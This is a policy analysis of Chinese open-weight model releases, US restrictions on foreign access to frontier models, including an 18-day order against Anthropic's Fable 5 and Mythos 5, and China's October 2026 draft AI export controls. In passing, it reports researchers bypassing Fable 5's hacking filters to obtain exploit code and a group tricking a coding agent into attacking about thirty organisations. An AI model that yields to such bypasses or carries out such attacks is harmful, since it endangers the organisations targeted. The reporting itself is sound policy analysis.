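The main benefit of open release for Chinese companies is that foreigners will use their models. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, kept its flagship closed in 2024. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, product director Li Zixuan said the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li said that Americans were reluctant to send data to a Chinese company's servers: "people just don't accept your API" (the interface through which customers' software uses a model on the developer's machines). Open release also helps companies that are short of chips reach more users, because others run the model for them.

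Open release also attracts staff and investors. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of open models, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). But investors who put in this much will eventually want profits, which could push these companies to close their best models.

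Releasing a model's weights costs its developer revenue. Cloud companies that didn't pay to train the model can sell access to it for little more than the cost of running it, so the developer has trouble earning back what it spent on training.

Some developers now use licences to recover some money from their open-weight models. Moonshot required large commercial users of its Kimi K2 model to credit it. Alibaba went further with Qwen3.8-Max, replacing its usual permissive licence with one that sets a $50 million revenue limit for competing hosting and coding businesses, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). Both companies have also sought a share of what outside hosts earn. These models still count as open-weight, but their largest users now face conditions.

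### Companies that keep their best models closed

Alibaba has the world's largest family of open models but has usually kept its best models closed. It launched three closed models in three days in spring 2026, including Qwen3.6-Plus, and said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", according to AI Central. It then kept Qwen3.7-Max closed too (*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*). Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers cared more about API revenue.

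In August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open model in its Max line. While the earlier Max models were closed, Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead among open models, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains. But on 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The new model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

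Commercial motives are a simpler explanation for the closure than obedience to MOFCOM, although the ministry had published its draft export controls a month earlier. Alibaba had closed its Max models long before the draft, and Webster notes that the company has the servers to reach customers itself and other cloud services to sell them. ByteDance, which also has plenty of servers, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed too.

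Open releases at the frontier therefore depend mostly on a few younger companies, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. These four face the same chip rules and similar investors, and they watch one another, so they are more likely to all close their models than if they decided independently. If each had a one in four chance of closing its next flagship, for example, independent decisions would give a 1 in 256 chance that all four would close. A free model of nearly the same quality also makes a closed one harder to sell, so each company that closes makes it easier for the next to close. Alibaba's decision in August shows the same pressure working in the other direction.

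The advantage of being the last company to keep publishing would slow such a retreat, since that company would have the world's open-model users to itself, along with the attention that made DeepSeek famous. Frontier releases could become rare without any order from Beijing, but they would probably not stop altogether. If few companies still wanted to release models openly, the government would lose less by forbidding such releases, but it would also have less reason to do so.

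### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will restrict open models to keep them from dissidents. Chinese internet users have to prove their identity, the authorities watch the platforms that reach large audiences, and developers train political limits into their models. A dissident group would need very expensive hardware to run one of the strongest models privately, and would probably leave a trail. If discontent grew large enough to overwhelm the police, it would threaten the Party with or without AI. Exiles can use open models freely, but they can also use American models.

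A serious cyberattack is a more likely trigger for Chinese restrictions. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, though it was well behind the best American models at hacking. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that Beijing might find models too dangerous to publish once they approach the level of Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations.

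Even then, Webster sees reasons for Beijing to wait, because China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers and a new open model helps only attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive but lack a good enough model. Cheung and Wang report a similar view from an engineer at Z.ai, that few people can run the largest models at a dangerous scale and that the United States, which can, already has better ones. But criminals can rent computers and smaller models keep improving, which makes this argument less reassuring.

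Embarrassment could lead Chinese officials to restrict open models sooner than concern about danger would. An article in Lawfare predicts that people will use these models for hacking that makes the Party look bad, and that regulation will follow. A single well-publicised attack on hospitals in a friendly country might be enough to prompt it. Webster also raises this possibility, and recalls the blame China received over Covid.

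An experiment showing that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon might also prompt controls. Webster notes that officials could then require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data or to train models to refuse. Users can remove refusals from a downloaded model, so safety would depend mainly on what the training data left out. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed a list of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights would help someone build such weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

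A model that escaped its operators' control would alarm Beijing too, but officials may expect it to happen in America first. Webster estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by roughly six months, which would give officials time to block upcoming releases. By Raschka's measure the lag is now only about three months, which would give them less time. Meinhardt and colleagues think a major incident could make the government act quickly, as it did when it suddenly cracked down on technology companies in late 2020.

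China's case for openness could weaken if its models succeed, even if no incident occurs. Publishing weights is a good strategy for a challenger that wants users and can't match its rivals' computing power, but a leader has more to protect. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

American restrictions on Chinese models could also affect China's decision to publish. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, American policymakers were discussing bans on open-weight models based on their country of origin. Under a ban, China would lose many of its American users and therefore part of its reason to publish. Cutting foreigners off from American closed models would strengthen that reason, because it would encourage them to choose models whose weights nobody can take back.

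## US limits on foreign access to frontier models, 2025–2026

The US government has tried twice to control foreigners' access to American AI models. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting exports of private model weights, then withdrew it in May before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two hosted models, then lifted the order 18 days later. American companies' own limits on Chinese customers have lasted longer than either measure.

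### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS, the US export control office, published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also contained the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally have refused, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have received the weights without a licence. If they stored the weights anywhere else, they would have had to use dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines, to guard against leaks.

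BIS did not restrict open-weight models, explaining that they had taken less computing power to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest of them, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open one. Each release of a stronger open model, including a Chinese one, would therefore have exempted more American closed models.

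The rule also covered closed models trained outside the United States on controlled American chips, regardless of who trained them, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). On paper, a Chinese developer with a large enough cluster of Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send its private weights to a customer in Brazil but not to publish them, which would have given it one more reason to publish.

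The rule would have governed where OpenAI and Anthropic could install their strongest models overseas, because they were not going to release those models openly to avoid a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, therefore goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. The rule did not restrict ordinary use, since approved data centres could still offer foreigners a controlled model through a programming interface.

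China's Ministry of Commerce protested the same day, calling the rule an abuse of export controls and promising to protect Chinese interests, but it did not restrict Chinese models in return. A week later DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, and within a month Xi Jinping had invited the company's founder to a meeting with business leaders. This is only weak evidence that China would not respond to US limits by restricting its own models, because the rule had not yet harmed any Chinese company.

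On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its staff not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. It promised a replacement.

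### Why export law leaves published weights alone

US export regulations cover technology and software, but not after publication. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified material as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Weights that anyone may download and share meet that test. BIS could therefore control a private transfer of weights to one foreign bank but not their release to the whole world. China's draft of October 2026 has the same oddity.

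BIS could rewrite its definition, but an American developer that wanted to publish would probably go to court. In the 1990s, judges found that encryption source code was protected speech, and a developer could argue that weights are too. The argument might fail, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works.

The Trump administration has also opposed such controls. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled that policymakers in Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier. He said the United States should export these models instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). American developers therefore face no export rule on publishing their weights, while Chinese developers must now register before publishing theirs.

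### Limits that companies set

American developers already kept most Chinese customers out. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, extended its ban to any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever it operates. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to hand over data or help the intelligence services. China also keeps American services out by requiring companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

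People in China can still connect through servers abroad or buy access from resellers. In the month that Anthropic tightened its terms, it detected a group that had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Company terms are more effective against ordinary Chinese businesses, which need contracts, invoices and reliable service.

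Developers also try to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without access to its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might generate, so developers have to look for patterns across many accounts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also began passing some suspected distillation requests to its weaker Opus 4.8 model, according to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. These requests still get answers, but the answers are less useful as training material.

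Distillation lets Chinese open-weight models gain some of the abilities of closed American models. Better safeguards against it should therefore make Chinese open models somewhat weaker or later, as may have happened with Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5. These safeguards slow Chinese developers but don't give Beijing a reason to forbid them from publishing their models.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using a classified test of hacking skill. The order barred using the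 scheme to require a licence for releasing a model.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought a model of this class too disruptive for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

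Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the filters. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

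At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreigner, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Anthropic could see roughly where a request came from but not the user's nationality, so it could not distinguish an Indian engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. Checking passports would not have been enough, because the rules treated foreigners with permanent residence as Americans. A business customer's software may also send requests automatically on behalf of hundreds of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace every internal tool that might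 be calling the two models unnoticed.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

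On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign staff. His letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it was the version with more safeguards.

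OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this but published no order. Other customers, including Americans, had to wait.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of attempts. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

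### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and the requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but here it was part of the basis for a rule that also applies to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the rule unprecedented.

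American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But this rule applies only if the technology is "released", and someone who uses a model through a service receives only the model's answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export.

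The government's best argument for treating chatbot access as an export is probably distillation, because training another model on enough of a chatbot's answers can reproduce part of its ability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying does not matter for software, it is hard to see why it should matter for a chatbot.

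Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's position at least plausible, because working attack code might be controlled technology whoever or whatever wrote it. But most of a model's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest. The government lifted the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left the question open.

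### A security step or an overreaction?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. He said that a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

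The dispute is mainly about whether the bypass gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could write the same demonstration attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the test on models that were already public. The government has published no competing test. If Anthropic was right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading a Chinese model.

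The better argument for the order is that the next bypass might have exposed more dangerous capabilities. The model underneath Fable 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Anthropic admits that someone will probably find a way past all its safeguards eventually. Officials had known about the problem for only a few days and could not be sure it was minor. A short pause also did less harm than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid might have.

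Even so, nationality was a poor criterion. An American criminal could have used the bypass, and a foreign spy could have lied about being American. A temporary halt for all users would have suited the danger better, and the shutdown had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality. The order also barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the filters.

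Some observers suspected other motives. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's approval. These explanations could all be true, but the Amazon report is the only trigger that both sides acknowledge.

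Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the shutdown taught foreign governments and companies that depending on American AI is itself a risk. They note that Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

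These companies took a marketing opportunity, but the timing doesn't support Graylin and Rosenwasser's claim that the releases were responses to the order. Training a leading model takes time, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready. Their usage figures have a similar problem. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among its top models in 2026, but most of that rise probably came before June. Developers who use a switching service also care more about price than large companies with long contracts do.

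The effect on trust is more plausible than the effect on sales. Large companies take months to change suppliers, and nearly all of them regained access to Fable 5 before they could have switched. But a manager choosing a supplier in 2027 can no longer assume that the US government won't interfere. Keeping a downloaded model as a backup costs little, and Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models.

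### Allied reactions

The letter made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, note that businesses and government users in friendly countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the order caused anger in Europe and hurt network defenders as well as potential attackers.

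The restoration of access also favoured Americans. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 26 June, foreign participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws, had to wait. Anthropic was still negotiating their access when the public got Fable 5 back.

Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American position to China's control over the supply of magnets. Both governments showed that they could cut off a product others rely on. But China kept supplying minerals to some countries while it cut off others, whereas in June the United States cut off allies and rivals alike.

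### What remains in December 2026

| Limit | Whom it is aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights | Every country outside a group of allies | BIS withdrew it in May 2025 |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every foreigner | Lutnick lifted it on 30 June 2026 |
| Company terms on location and ownership | China and a few other countries | In force |
| Safeguards against distillation | All users, but mainly Chinese developers | In force |
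| Early government access to new models | Nobody by nationality | Voluntary, under the June executive order |
| Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Companies with Chinese parents | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users, as BIS decides | House passed it in January 2026; still pending on 30 June |

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, which would remove much of the legal doubt about the June order. Rozenshtein observes that the House evidently thought BIS lacked this power. But BIS still has the instrument it used in June, and the withdrawal does not stop Lutnick from sending another letter to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

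The June order would not have counted as event L, the American limit whose effect on China the forecast has to estimate, because it lasted 18 days instead of the required thirty and American customers lost the models too. China's response is still informative because Beijing did not resume its suspended mineral controls or stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 less than four weeks after the order ended.

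An order aimed only at China would be much easier to carry out than a broader one. Companies already sort customers by location and ownership, so they could comply without cutting off other customers, and allies would have little reason to object. The order would mostly turn existing company policy into law, though Chinese users would lose whatever access they now get through resellers and foreign servers. Beijing could not easily protest the loss of services it does not allow the Chinese public to use. Washington could therefore impose such a limit with few drawbacks, and it would give China less cause to retaliate than a new restriction on chips would.

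## China's draft export controls on AI, October 2026

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export would be banned or require a licence. The list includes the technology behind the country's largest AI models. The draft comes closer than any other Chinese measure to limiting open-weight models, but it would still let companies publish their models with little delay. It came 126 days after the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, though much of it has no visible connection with that order.

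### A summer of closed-door talks

Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the talks, which involved the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. AsiaOne noted in October that Reuters had reported in July that officials had raised the possibility of restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, even unreleased ones.

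The options under discussion formed tiers, from registering basic tools (level 1 on the scale for model weights) to a ban that would keep the most capable future models in China (level 4). The only proposal known outside the meetings came from a roundtable of legal scholars and had no official standing. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported on 8 July that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change because open models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier.

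On 21 July the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. Regulators were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai how to limit transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported that the plans also covered training data and chip technology. Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) listed model weights among the targets.

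Six days after the Financial Times report, Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open model in the world. Officials had the chance to stop the release and did not, which suggests they were not determined to keep models of that class in China.

The July reports relied on unnamed sources, but MOFCOM confirmed in October that it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before publishing the draft. The companies probably had some influence, because the draft exempts most of the ways they already do business abroad.

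### What the ministries published

The draft, Announcement No. 48 of MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would revise a catalogue that the two ministries have adjusted several times since 2001. Companies may never export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited part, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 edition. Officials review exports of technologies in the much longer restricted part under procedures set out in other Chinese laws.

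This catalogue is separate from the lists of dual-use goods that China used to control gallium and rare earths. China's rule on foreign products containing Chinese minerals belongs to the dual-use system, so a foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model would apparently not need Beijing's permission to sell it.

The 40 new entries cover three industries:

| Field | Entries | Examples of proposed bans | Examples of proposed licence requirements |
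|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23 | Technology for generating malicious code with AI; models trained on core state data | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; core technology of the largest models |
| Biomedicine | 5 | Chinese-owned platforms for cell and gene therapy | Methods for finding new targets for such therapies |
| Solar power | 12 | Production of perovskite and tandem solar modules | Polysilicon lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year |

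The AI entries concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. They would ban exports of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times. The list also includes designs for stacked AI chips, which matches the July reports about chip technology.

In answers to reporters published on its website, MOFCOM said the draft controls apply to transactions that move restricted technology out of China. They do not cover goods made with a listed technology, and MOFCOM promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

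### Three tests for a large model

The draft covers the core technology of any large model that meets any of three tests, for computing (10^26 operations), size (two trillion parameters) or world ranking (the top ten). Chinese models will usually meet the size test before the computing test.

A common approximation for the computing used in a model's main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and T is the number of tokens in the training text. With 50 trillion tokens, C reaches 10^26 only if N is above roughly 330 billion. But in a mixture-of-experts model, which most large Chinese models are, only a small part of the network works on each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 percent. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters and the same proportion would use 154 billion at a time, and training it would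 take about 4.6 × 10^25 operations. That is less than half the computing threshold, although the model is well above the size threshold.

The formula leaves out the later stage of training, when a model practises tasks by trial and error. That stage now takes more computation than it used to, so a developer could cross 10^26 without making the model bigger or training it on more text.

A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. This might reduce quality only slightly, since Z.ai says its newest design lets a model match others three or four times its size. The ranking test would still cover such a model if it ranked high enough. But a ranking depends on who compiles it and which benchmarks they use, and a developer can't be sure how its model will rank before other people have tried it. Under the temporary registration rule, exporters must judge for themselves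 whether their technology is on the list.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same computing threshold, 10^26 operations, to decide which closed models needed an export licence. In May 2025, six days after BIS told its staff not to enforce that rule, the Chinese think tank CCID circulated a translation of the rule's main contents to help Chinese government departments. A copy is on a MOFCOM server. MOFCOM may have taken the number from elsewhere, since several other rules use it, but its officials had access to the translation well before they wrote their draft.

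### Kimi K3 and a successor of the same size

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to China's Science and Technology Daily, so it is above the size threshold. However, its weights have been public since July, and the Ministry of Commerce exempts public material, so the weights are at level 0. Moonshot or a foreign bank can install K3 on the bank's servers without asking for permission. Only technology that Moonshot hasn't published, such as details of how it trained the model, could still fall under the controls.

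Now suppose that Moonshot finishes another model with 2.8 trillion parameters and has not yet published it. The procedure would depend on how the model leaves China:

| How foreigners get the successor | Today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public download of the weights | Register first | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Register first | Ordinary licence |
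| Installation in Moonshot's own data centre abroad | Register first | Automatic licence |
| App, website or programming interface | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small version that runs on a phone or other device | Nothing | Nothing |

The scale for model weights covers only public downloads. The successor is at level 1 on that scale today and would move to level 2 under the draft.

The exemption for public material lets Moonshot avoid the ordinary licence. If a foreign bank wants the successor on its own servers, Moonshot can publish the weights under the automatic licence and then install them freely, because they are now public. The draft gives developers with such customers a new reason to publish. This route doesn't help if the bank pays for a private version trained for its needs, or if Moonshot earns more by keeping the model closed.

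An ordinary licence would be an obstacle to open releases. China's regulations on technology trade give officials up to 30 working days to review an application and up to 15 more to check the signed contract, or about nine weeks in all. The procedure would also be awkward to apply to a public release, since millions of people may download a model without signing a contract with its developer. If Beijing wants open releases to continue under a licensing system, it almost has to make the licence automatic. MOFCOM has promised nearly that. Its spokesperson said the system would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file.

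One rule in the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. MOFCOM seems to have purpose-built attack tools in mind, but a strong general model can write malicious code too. If officials judged a model by what it can do, they could use this ban to stop the release of a successor to K3 without refusing a licence or changing how the draft treats downloads.

### The first registrations

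Registration has been compulsory since 16 October and will remain so until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. It also covers exports already under way. The company has to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements suit a contract with a foreign factory better than an open-weight model that anyone can download.

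DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters report, described this as state approval, but the Chinese wording is milder. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) quotes the account as saying that the companies had smoothly gone through the registration formalities and then completed open-source release and licensing abroad.

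财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covered "some recently released and upcoming models". A company can apparently register several models at once, including unfinished ones, so the duty need not delay a launch. Registration also gives MOFCOM information about upcoming models, which the ministry had no regular source for before.

Still, all the evidence on how registration works comes from one state-linked account that obviously wants to reassure people. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as writing that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax immediately answered Reuters. The account mentioned no application that had run into trouble, but it would probably not have reported one.

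Releases are better evidence of whether China is restricting access, and they continued. DeepSeek published its internal software for running models on 20 October. By 22 October the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available to download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November.

Some Chinese companies welcomed the draft. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that small companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits were, so they had held back abroad. A brokerage analyst expected foreign customers to trust Chinese models more now that a procedure existed. The draft may not end the guessing, since companies must still decide for themselves whether the list covers a technology.

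The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Neither ministry had published a final catalogue by early December, so the automatic licence is still a proposal.

### The official account and its doubters

MOFCOM says the draft targets no country, a statement that Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) and other outlets repeated. The statement is literally true, as none of the restrictions is aimed at Americans. The mineral ban of December 2024, by contrast, applied only to the United States.

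The draft does favour some countries, however. MOFCOM promised "more convenience and support" for exports that members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, technology sharing and rule-making. This resembles the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave companies from friendly countries easier terms. A state can target a rival by exempting everyone else, but the promise is too vague to show whether Beijing intends that.

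Outside observers mostly described the draft as part of China's rivalry with the United States. Reuters called it the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing sees as vital to security and to competition with the United States. In July the Trivium China Podcast had already pictured both governments restricting Chinese open models, with Beijing limiting their spread abroad and Washington limiting their spread into America. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the outflow of models, though it was not doing so.

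Thorbecke's reading is the most persuasive of these because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Whatever MOFCOM intended, it now has a procedure that a model's weights must pass through, which it did not have before October.

### Four explanations

The draft might be an answer to the American order of June 2026, a response to China's own security fears, an attempt to keep valuable technology at home, or a bargaining counter for talks with Washington. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

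| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected wording | Expected scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the US order | Soon after 12 June | A reference to the order, or an offer to withdraw | Use of models through a service, as in the order |
| Security fears | After a model showed dangerous skills | Misuse, attacks, loss of control | Dangerous abilities, however foreigners obtain them |
| Keeping valuable technology | When China leads a field | Technical limits that move as the field advances | Know-how in any leading industry |
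| Bargaining | Before a summit or a truce deadline | Hints that the rule is negotiable | Something Washington wants |

#### An answer to the June order

Most of China's recent mineral controls followed an American measure within ten days. The AI draft came 126 days after the American order, which by then had not been in force for 108 days. Beijing had prepared the mineral controls in advance, so a reply in a new field might reasonably take longer. But the ministries can change this catalogue quickly. On 28 August 2020, 22 days after President Trump issued an order against TikTok, they added the kind of recommendation technology the app depends on, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

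The draft's scope is even harder to explain as an attempt to mirror the American order, because MOFCOM excluded apps, websites and programming interfaces from its controls. The United States had claimed that giving someone access to a model is an export, a theory that Mayer Brown (2026) described as novel. China could have used the same theory to cut off foreign users of its chatbots.

The best evidence for retaliation is that the talks began in June, the same month as the American order. The idea that Reuters reported in July, restricting overseas access to the best Chinese models, also resembles that order much more than the October draft does. The order may have started the discussion, even though the draft no longer resembles it. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the order, and that release alone could have prompted Chinese officials to ask what their own companies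 were about to publish.

MOFCOM's wording doesn't suggest retaliation either. The ministry cited other countries' controls only as a precedent and did not offer to drop the draft in exchange for US concessions.

#### Fear of misuse

Security gets the most space in MOFCOM's explanation. The ministry warned that attackers could use technology for generating malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. The proposed bans are consistent with these concerns. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing but also led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

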